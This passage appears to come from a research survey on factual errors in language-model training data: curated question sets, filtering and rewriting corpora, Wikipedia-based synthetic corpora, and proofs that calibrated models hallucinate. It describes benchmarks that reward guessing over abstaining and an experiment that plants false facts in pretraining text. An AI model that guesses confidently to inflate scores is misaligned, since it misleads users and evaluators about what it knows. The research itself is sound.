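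An answer that was correct when checked can later become wrong. TruthfulQA includes a question about when the most recent pandemic occurred, and its answer of 2019 will be right only until the next one. SimpleQA's workers avoided this by tying such questions to a point in time. They could ask about a character's partner in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*, but not simply about her partner. They weren't allowed to add "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought it would make the dataset contrived. Requiring answers that don't change keeps a test usable for years. A training set with the same requirement would leave out current office-holders, prices and laws, which people often ask about, while one without it would need regular rechecking.

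Sometimes the question is clear but the sources disagree. The History Channel's website and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A checker could settle this by finding the naval record, but that takes much longer than comparing two web pages. For numbers, a range is often enough. The answer key gave the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour as 105 km, and one model answered 103. Haas and colleagues changed the key to accept anything from 103 to 107. A range works for grading, but a training text needs a definite statement. "About 105 km" would be more honest than the exact figure and would show the model how to express uncertainty.

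Disputes among experts are the hardest to resolve, since more searching may only turn up more disagreement. Error rates in expert-written tests suggest how common such disputes are. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of its questions and estimated that 6.5% contained errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they examined. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by specialists to be as difficult as possible. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, reported in 2025 that published research directly contradicted about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology answers. The exam's organisers later put the figure for biology, chemistry and health at about 18%. Some of these errors are plain mistakes rather than disputes, but few people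 are qualified to tell the difference.

Answers are easiest to check when many reliable pages give them, but models are also most likely to know those answers already, except where there are popular misconceptions.

### The labour for a million items

The work takes N × k × t / 60 hours, where N is the number of questions, k is the number of people who work on each question, and t is the number of minutes each person spends per question. SimpleQA's procedure needs at least two people per question, one to write it and find a source and another to answer it independently. Ten minutes per person is a modest assumption, since Lin and colleagues thought two minutes might have been too short just for answering.

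For a million questions, this comes to about 333,000 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 185 person-years, or about four months for 500 people. At $30 an hour, the wages would be $10 million. If each person took two minutes instead of ten, the total would be 37 person-years and $2 million. If 12% of drafts failed the check for conflicting sources, as in SimpleQA Verified, the workers would need to start with about 1.14 million drafts to end up with a million questions. That would raise the first estimate to 210 person-years, which a large AI company could still afford.

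The remaining errors are harder to deal with than the wages. *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test of human labelling at a larger scale, with a set of 20,713 questions called Pinocchio. Ten undergraduates rewrote claims from existing fact-checking collections as questions, with the answers "yes", "no" or "not sure enough". Two authors reviewed 210 questions and judged 92.4% of the labels correct. When the students relabelled samples of one another's questions, they agreed 85.6% of the time. One question is whether gas prices have gone up 99% since Obama became president, with no end date given.

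| Basis for the rate | Faulty items | Number in a million |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, third worker's answers | 2.8% | 28,000 |
| TruthfulQA, outside researchers | 6–7% | 60,000–70,000 |
| Pinocchio, authors' review | 7.6% | 76,000 |
| SimpleQA Verified, removals for conflicting sources | 12% | 120,000 |

The rates measure slightly different things, and the TruthfulQA and SimpleQA Verified figures are probably too high for the reasons above. Even the lowest rate would leave 28,000 faulty items in a set meant to be reliable. Each faulty item would count a hundred times as much as a new answer under the objective that Ilina and colleagues propose.

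Adding checkers removes some kinds of error much faster than others. Two checkers are enough to deal with careless mistakes. SimpleQA's third worker made 13 such mistakes in 1,000 questions. If two people make them independently at that rate, both will do so on about 170 questions in a million, and they will rarely give the same wrong answer.

A question with two defensible answers is different. If a checker finds the first answer with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the chance that k checkers all agree is

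pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ.

When both answers are equally easy to find, two checkers agree half the time and three agree a quarter of the time. But if 90% of checkers find the first answer, perhaps because it is on Wikipedia, two agree 82% of the time, three 73% and five 59%, so most such questions would pass even with five checkers. The same reasoning suggests that SimpleQA's error rate is an underestimate. If its third worker caught only half of the faulty questions, the true rate would be 5.6%.

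The extra hours would probably be better spent on the questions most likely to be faulty. Haas and colleagues used several models with web search to find conflicting sources before reviewing them. If software did this for a million questions and flagged 12%, two people could each spend half an hour on every flagged question. The total would be 120,000 hours, or 67 person-years. That is about a third of the first estimate, even though each flagged question would get three times as long. The software would still miss an error if every page it found had copied it from the same source.

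## Filtering and rewriting the pretraining corpus

A curated set does not remove errors from the pretraining corpus. Removing them would be more direct, since a model that was never trained on the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is less likely to make it. It would take more than 70,000 person-years for people to read the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix at two minutes each, so developers use software instead.

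### How filters choose text

The filters that need the least computing are lists of websites to block or keep, and simple rules, such as one against pages with hardly any full sentences. Developers then often use a model to score the remaining pages. In *CuraWeb* (2026), rules left 34.2 billion documents, and a model scored each one for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Removing every document with a low score on any of the four left 23.2 billion. These scores don't measure factual accuracy, so a well-written, harmless page claiming that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck could still pass.

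Many of these scores measure how closely a page resembles documents that developers consider good. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a method in which developers pick a small set of such documents and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text. They then score every web page by how likely it is to belong to the good set, and keep the top fraction. A curated question-and-answer set could serve as the good set, but the classifier would then favour pages that look like short questions with answers, so a page of false trivia would score highly.

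*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) applies ten existing classifiers to 3.01 million documents from 532,628 websites. Six predict how useful a document will be for pretraining, and four identify its topic. The paper calls predicted usefulness "quality" but notes that it only approximates later test scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) shows that formatting alone can change a classifier's decision. Reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia articles reversed the decision of FineWeb-Edu, a classifier for educational text, for about 7% of them and let in documents it would otherwise have rejected.

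Some developers do include accuracy when rating documents. For *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English and French models, a language model rated 250,000 web documents in each language on criteria that included factual reliability. The developers then trained a much smaller classifier on these ratings and ran it on the rest. It processed 6.5 billion English documents in about 2,800 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.5 milliseconds per document. At that speed, it can detect tone and layout but can't check claims against other sources. Its single score also combines accuracy with the other criteria, so a polished but false page may score as well as a messy but accurate one.

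Developers who choose filters by test scores have little incentive to give factual accuracy more weight. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports a trial in which a Llama model scored documents from 0 to 5 and was told to put misinformation in the lowest band. The classifier trained on those scores reached an aggregate accuracy of 0.513, compared with 0.538 for the best alternative.

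*AutoData* (2026) comes closest to a filter for truth, with a prompt that tells a Gemini model to quote each clearly false statement in a document and explain why it is wrong. The model must rely on general knowledge and list nothing when it is uncertain, because the researchers consider false alarms worse than missed errors. This should catch the error in a page that dates the end of the First World War to 1922, but not a wrong birthday for an obscure person.

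### The arithmetic of an imperfect filter

Suppose a corpus contains one billion claims, 5% of them false, and a classifier correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 950 million | 50 million | 5% |
| Kept | 855 million | 5 million | 0.6% |
| Deleted | 95 million | 45 million | 32% |

The filter makes the corpus much cleaner, but about two-thirds of the claims it deletes are true. In general, if a share f of the claims is false and the classifier has accuracy a on both kinds, the false share of what it keeps is

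f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + (1 − f)a].

Developers can trade one type of mistake for the other. A more cautious filter that deletes 1% of the true claims and half of the false ones would lose only 9.5 million true claims but leave 25 million false ones, or 2.6% of the claims that remain.

An accuracy of 90% is optimistic for most subjects. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that two automatic checkers judged about 83% and 84% of claims from biographies correctly, even with Wikipedia pages to check them against. If the filter were 84% accurate on both true and false claims, it would leave 8 million false claims and delete 152 million true ones.

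Web text is often harder to judge than a biography. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 datasets used in misinformation research and had eight experts assess claims from 29 of them. Each expert found at least half of the claims they saw impossible to judge without a search. A typical problematic claim mentions "the senator" without giving a name. Without search, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 89% on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia sentences, but only 51% on LIAR, which consists of political statements. Poor labels and missing context in the datasets explain some of that difference.

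Filtering with a classifier trained on such data can make the corpus worse. In one of the datasets, nearly all tweets that mention politicians or contain the word "vaccines" are labeled "false", so a filter trained on it could remove accurate reporting on both subjects.

A filter's mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A model judge was trained mostly on the same web, so it is likely to keep popular misconceptions and delete true claims that are surprising or little known. The texts about the Australian capital make just two competing claims, and a judge will probably give the same verdict each time it meets one of them. It will remove nearly all 300 errors if it has the capital right, but it may remove the 700 correct texts instead if it has the misconception. If it made independent mistakes on 10% of the texts, it would keep 630 that name Canberra and 30 that name Sydney, raising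 the correct share from 70% to 95%. Adding one checked answer raised it only to 70.03%.

### Continued training on Wikipedia

Another way to get a cleaner corpus is to use only trusted sources. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) took a pretrained model with 1.3 billion weights and trained it further on Wikipedia alone. They had models continue 16,000 opening sentences, used software to identify names in the new text, and measured the share of those names that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. They also measured the share of continuations that followed from a sentence in Wikipedia.

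| Version of the 1.3-billion-weight model | Names not in the article | Continuations supported |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| More training on Wikipedia | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with the article's title before each sentence | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| The same, with loss only on the second half of each sentence | 31.6% | 7.6% |

These figures are for true opening sentences. Plain training on Wikipedia made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues blame cutting documents into pieces, which can separate a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" from the name of the person it describes. The model may then connect the fact with someone else who appears in similar text. Putting the article's title before every sentence restores the link to the right person.

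Lee and colleagues changed the loss to ignore the model's errors on the first half of each sentence, so that training concentrated on the words that complete the claim and can make it false. For example, the words "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false, but adding "a Lutheran minister" makes the sentence false.

The same changes lowered the rate of unsupported names from 33.3% to 18.3% in a model with 530 billion weights. The rate fell to 14.5% when the researchers also made the model choose words less randomly later in a sentence, but this made its text much less varied.

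The measure of name errors is crude, because it counts a true name as an error if the article doesn't mention it. A model can also improve its score by repeating the name in the article's title, which may explain why support rose by far fewer percentage points than name errors fell. Both measures favour a model trained on Wikipedia, so the failure of plain training is stronger evidence that the model needed the same facts in a form that made clear what each one was about.

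### SYNTH, a corpus generated from Wikipedia

Pleias, a French AI company, trained models from scratch on text generated from reference works. Its announcement, *SYNTH* (2025), presents the corpus as an alternative to web archives, and *It's All Training* (2026) gives a full account. The sources are 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from a list of about 50,000 "vital" topics that Wikipedia's contributors think every encyclopedia should cover. Pleias added articles on law, medicine and chemistry, along with 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, many of them recipes. It used these to generate almost 80 billion tokens, about 80% of them in English.

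The main part of the corpus consists of questions and answers. One model writes questions about a passage, with the difficulty, type of user and kind of reasoning set at random. Another receives the question, the passage and a related passage, and writes its reasoning and an answer. The reasoning includes symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain. Every passage goes through this process about a hundred times. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, editing, creative writing and answering questions from supplied documents.

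A fifth of the questions have no answer, make no sense or are ambiguous, so they call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Pleias included them because a corpus in which every question has a confident answer would teach a model always to answer. Ordinary curated sets also teach this habit.

To test the corpus itself, Pleias trained three models of the same design, with about 600 million weights, on different texts.

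| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia, about 17 passes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |

Pleias fine-tuned the models trained on Wikipedia and PDFs so that they could answer questions. These models still scored close to 25% on the multiple-choice test, which is what guessing among four options would produce, so the format may understate what they learned. The open-ended results are a fairer comparison, and they agree with the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that training on Wikipedia's text helps a model much less than training on the same facts in a more suitable form.

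Pleias then asked models about 500 subjects from the source articles and used another model to check each claim against the relevant article. Of the claims that the article confirmed or contradicted, the 600-million-weight SYNTH model got 79% right. Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B, trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, got 66%. At a larger size, the SYNTH model and two models trained on web text all got 82% to 83%.

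The largest SYNTH model did much worse on subjects outside its source articles. On 600 such subjects, it declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% on the source subjects, and its accuracy when it did answer dropped from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many weights at a time, declined to answer on only 7% of the outside subjects and was 81% accurate on the rest. On SimpleQA's obscure questions, the 600-million-weight SYNTH model scored 1.9%. A model can learn the contents of a small, trusted set of sources efficiently and abstain more often on other subjects, but such a set can't replace the coverage of the web.

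Pleias also trained a version of its 600-million-parameter model without the written reasoning in the training text. This version remembered facts about as well as the original, but it scored 33.5% instead of 42.6% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Pleias trained each version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### How much false text changes an answer

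The value of removing falsehoods depends on how much harm they do. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) measured that harm by continuing the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. They paired well-known facts with plausible errors, such as that the fastest animal is a tiger rather than a cheetah, or that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. They produced many texts for each version, in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, academic papers and social media. The training text covered 52 facts, and they varied how much of it was false.

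| False share of the training text | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The abstract gives the "over 55%" figure for all shares of false text from 50% up, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90% and above. Another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. Excluding those, taken as about 30% of all answers, roughly 10% of the rest were false when a tenth of the text was false, and 43% when half of it was. Both figures are close to the share of false text, as expected from the training loss.

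The models could also generate justifications for their new answers. After training on false text, one model's output justified a wrong atomic number for helium with the claim that helium has four protons, when it has two. Scores on TruthfulQA stayed mostly stable, so a developer who relied on that test might have missed the change.

The experiment concentrates texts about the same fact more than real pretraining does, where they are scattered among billions of others. But it suggests that the overall share of false claims in a corpus is the wrong measure to use. A filter could reduce that share to 0.6% and still leave a misconception in most of the texts on its subject, and the model would probably repeat it.

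### Errors in the reference works

Lee and colleagues and Pleias both treat Wikipedia as correct, but it sometimes contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English edition and used a language model with search to look for conflicting statements elsewhere in it. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed conflicts for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because the system may have missed some conflicts.

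In one case, a table dated the creation of the French title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, but the text of the same article dated it to 1515. The first duke was born in 1492, so somebody probably copied the wrong year. Conflicts were most common in history articles and much less common in mathematics.

The actual error rate could be lower than 3.3%, because one of two conflicting statements may be right, or higher, because the figure misses errors that no other article contradicts. Even a low error rate matters for a corpus like SYNTH, which draws on the same list of vital articles and uses each passage about a hundred times, so one wrong date in the source could produce about a hundred confident wrong answers.

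Software can help find such errors but can't yet resolve them alone. Almost half of the flagged facts were consistent with the rest of Wikipedia. Given a contradicted fact and a consistent one from a harder set of 955, the best automatic system ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. But eight experienced editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with the program than without it. The researchers' estimates imply that the English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts. If the program flagged 6% of them and a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 14,000 person-years.

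### Rewriting, and who decides

Instead of deleting text, developers can have a model rewrite it, and many already do. *It's All Training* lists NVIDIA, MiniMax and the makers of Kimi among the developers that trained recent models partly on rephrased text. Developers usually want to improve the wording without changing the content, but models can introduce errors as they rewrite. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model judge examined 10,000 documents from each of two machine-written collections. It found factual errors in 15% of the documents when the generating system started from 10 billion tokens of source text, and in 9% when it started from 50 billion. Both rates were higher than for real text.

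In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a more ambitious plan for his AI company, xAI. He wrote on X that its model Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much garbage.

The filter arithmetic shows how difficult this would be. Suppose a model rewrites every claim it judges false, again with 90% accuracy on both true and false claims. Suppose also that rewriting a false claim always corrects it, and rewriting a true claim always makes it false. The model would fix 45 million false claims, miss 5 million and make 95 million true ones false. The corpus would then contain 100 million false claims, or 10%, twice as many as before. Under these assumptions, the final share of false claims is 1 − a, regardless of the original share.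 Rewriting therefore helps only if the model's error rate is lower than the corpus's original share of false claims.

A more cautious editor that wrongly changed only 0.1% of the true claims and corrected 30% of the false ones would reduce the false share from 5% to 3.6%. *AutoData* tries to encourage this caution with an instruction to list only clear errors. The remaining errors would tend to be ones the model shared with its sources, and a successor trained on the rewritten text would no longer see the passages that disagreed with the model.

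Musk also asked users of X to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true. People who disagree about which statements qualify would produce different corpora. Yee (2025), in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, argues that communities judge misinformation by their own standards, which change over time. On this view, a classifier trained on such judgments is more like a recommender system, which predicts what a community will accept, than a detector of truth. Yee doubts that larger fixed datasets would solve the problem and prefers to keep sampling new judgments.

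The argument is strongest for politics and unsettled science. It applies much less to facts such as the capital of Australia or the atomic number of helium, on which people with very different values agree. But even professional fact-checkers differ in how they rate claims that fall between true and false. When Thibault and colleagues combined their datasets, they had to reconcile separate rating schemes and chose to count "mostly true" as true and "mostly false" as false. A company that cleans its own corpus makes thousands of such decisions, usually without publishing them. Pleias records the source of each text in SYNTH and has released the source material, so outsiders can at least compare the texts with their sources.

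### Reasons to keep fiction and falsehoods

Even a perfect filter might remove too much. Without fiction in its training text, a model would not know that a user's question about the Three Laws of Robotics concerns Asimov's stories. People also ask about hoaxes and conspiracy theories, often without realising that they are false, and a model needs to know the claims before it can explain what is wrong with them.

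Deleting false claims one at a time would also damage the texts that refute them. An article refuting the myth that people use only 10% of their brains has to state the myth. A filter that removed only the myth would leave a rebuttal without the claim it rebuts, and one that removed the whole article would also remove the correction.

It's possible to overstate this argument. A model that knows Canberra is Australia's capital can reject Sydney, or any other city, without having seen anyone make the mistake. Exposure to the falsehood matters more when no simple fact contradicts it, as with an invented quotation or the faked picture of the Ryanair window.

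However, a model doesn't need many copies of a hoax to recognise it. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, false answers stayed below 10% when a tenth of the texts about a fact were false. Developers could therefore keep fiction, fact-checks and some examples of common myths, and filter mainly on subjects where false texts outnumber true ones. Alternatively, they could keep everything and tag it by source.

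## Why an error-free corpus still produces invented answers

A model trained on a pretraining corpus with no false statements would still invent some answers. Kalai and colleagues proved this in 2025 for calibrated base models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the proof and tests a remedy.

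The proof needs a condition because some programs never make an error. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, and neither is one that copies a random text from an error-free corpus. But neither program matches the distribution of the training text, which is the aim of pretraining.

### Judging and producing statements

Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays, divided into valid texts V and errors E. An honest "I don't know" belongs to V. The training texts come from a probability distribution p with no errors, so p(E) = 0. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that it generates an error.

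The proof relates this rate to a different task, sorting valid texts from errors. Imagine a pile of texts in which half come from p and half are random members of E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for the pile. It accepts a text x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects x otherwise. If m is the share of the pile that it misclassifies, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

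Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. When it accepts an error, that text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. When it rejects valid texts, the argument relies on the model being calibrated. Suppose the rejected texts have a total probability of 0.3 in the training distribution. A calibrated model also gives them a total of 0.3. Little of that can go to valid texts, since each gets at most 1/|E| and together they get at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

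### Calibration

Let T be the set of texts the classifier accepts. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)| is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of the training distribution that does. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a minimal test for a weather forecaster, whose average predicted chance of rain should match the share of days with rain.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If we multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a factor s and rescale the total to 1, the slope of the training loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T). A model that gives T a probability of 0.6 when the correct probability is 0.5 could lower its loss by reducing s slightly below 1. The same effect produced the 70% for Canberra in the earlier example.

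Suppose the training distribution includes someone's birthday, but the corpus, a finite sample of that distribution, omits it. A question about that birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

| Model | m | δ | Lower limit on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | None | 0 |
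| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

The corpus gives a model no way to work out the right date, so the model could get it right only by luck. A model that abstains avoids errors, but only by departing completely from the training distribution, in which people state the date.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats confident hallucination as a failure of calibration, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. This is compatible with the proof that calibration leads to errors, because the proof uses the word in a different sense. The model in the table's first row is calibrated in both senses, since it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each is right with that probability. A user who asks for the birthday still sees a single date with no sign of how unlikely it is to be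 right.

### Facts without a pattern

A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to new words, but birthdays have no such pattern. Nobody knows how many birthdays a corpus omits, though a method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate. For example, if 20 of the 100 birds that a birdwatcher records belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

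Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possibilities. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

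If a corpus contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once (a singleton rate of 20%), the lower limit on a calibrated model's hallucination rate is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the limit falls to 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger. The often-repeated claim that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% hallucinations is therefore an approximation for very large corpora. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate in the larger example would be at most 20.1%, so the limit could not be much higher.

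The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* allows the model to memorize every answer in its training data, including the birthdays mentioned only once (the singletons). The errors fall on questions that the data never answer. The proof uses the singletons only to estimate how common those questions are.

For country capitals, the singleton rate is nearly zero and the formula sets no limit, which fits the observation that models rarely get capitals wrong. The formula also sets no limit for yes-or-no questions, because K is 1 and the second term alone is 2.

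Models also make errors that don't come from missing facts. They are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear in several places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Cleaner training text would do little to fix either problem.

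### A curated set in which every fact appears once

Suppose a model trains only on 100,000 questions about birthdays, sampled independently from a large population, and no person appears twice. The singleton rate is 1, and the limit for a calibrated model on new questions from the same population is 1 − 0.005 − 0.329, or about 67%. With a million training questions, it is 88%. The model might answer every training question correctly, but a sample without repeats implies a much larger population, so the next question will almost certainly be about someone who is not in the set.

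Curators, however, don't sample independently. They remove repeats on purpose, as Haas and colleagues did with SimpleQA. A list of every country's capital has a singleton rate of 1 because each capital appears once, but it leaves no capital out. Copying each entry would reduce the rate to 0 without adding any facts. The formula doesn't apply in either case. The important figure for a curated set is the share of users' questions it answers, and curators have to measure that directly.

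The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when the distributions differ. That seems right if users ask about more unusual things than the corpus covers, but they may instead ask mostly about familiar ones. If the model had perfectly learned the facts behind 95% of questions and invented answers to 90% of the rest, its overall error rate would be 4.5%.

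An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defined truth by the training distribution. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer proof avoids this problem by assuming that texts are already divided into valid ones and errors.

### Two ways to avoid errors

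Kalai and colleagues describe a system that shows hallucination isn't inevitable. It has a question-and-answer database and a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. A curated dataset would make a good database for it. The system combines the two ways around the theorem, repeating memorized answers and abstaining, but it would decline most of what people ask of a language model.

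If abstentions are added to the corpus, a calibrated model can learn to abstain at the right rate without learning when to abstain. Suppose 40% of the replies to birthday questions in the corpus are "I don't know". The calibrated model in the supplementary proof would then abstain on 40% of the birthdays it had never seen and invent dates for the other 60%. A real model might do somewhat better by picking up clues about which people are obscure.

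The theorem covers only pretraining, and later training can move a model away from the distribution of its corpus. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

### Tests that reward guessing

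Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers choose models and training methods by their scores on tests that favour guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that picks a random date for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing gives it a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score an "I don't know" below a helpful reply that contained errors.

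OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show this effect. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 20.6% for o4-mini and 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, which abstains more often. When the instructions prohibited abstaining, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, so its original lower score had come from abstaining.

### A stated threshold with a matching penalty

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

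At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.) A model that has a probability c of being right can expect

c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3

points for answering, which is positive only if c is above 0.75. It gains 0.6 points on average when it is 90% likely to be right and loses 0.6 when it is 60% likely. A random birthday loses almost 3. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

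Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams and research on classifiers. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty rule and that popular tests should adopt it, since separate hallucination tests attract little attention. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstaining also leaves out useful hedges such as "I would guess".

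The researchers tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. To reduce hallucinations, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this method appeared to make performance worse. Grok 4's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 36%. With the scoring rule stated, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, however, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that comparison involves a different method.

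The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the rule gives developers a reason to adopt cautious methods, but it doesn't make an existing model follow the rule well.

### Later tests of the remedy

Smaller models follow the rule much less. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more often, but their average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, changing the threshold made almost no difference, so a high abstention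 rate can be a response to the prompt's wording.

In a further test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Missing information about their own accuracy can't fully explain that result, although some models seemed to use their own confidence as well as the stated probability.

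GPT-4o uses its confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it abstained more often as its confidence fell, even with no stated threshold, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. This built-in tendency may be hard to override with an instruction.

Training can help, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identified a technical reason why early attempts failed. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are right and half are wrong. At t = 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at t = 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After both steps, each pair becomes 1 and −1, so the model receives the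 same signal whatever the penalty.

He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 30,000 questions with known answers, stating a different threshold each time. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate on eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. This is the clearest evidence that a single model can learn to adjust its answers to the stated threshold, although 81% is still below the 90% target.

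Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found no consistent gain from reinforcement learning with a smaller training budget. They had more success training a second copy of the model to judge the original's answers, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions. With this second model, the system answered 30.9% of new trivia questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. With a filter based on the original model's own confidence, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. But on a different question set, the system with the second model still scored worse than one that never answered.

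### What a curated set would need

Curators need only a list of correct answers to penalize wrong ones, and the same list works for any model. They don't have to predict which questions a particular model will fail, because a model that often gets a question wrong will score better by abstaining on it. Fine-tuning on written examples of "I don't know", by contrast, requires someone to find out first what the model doesn't know.

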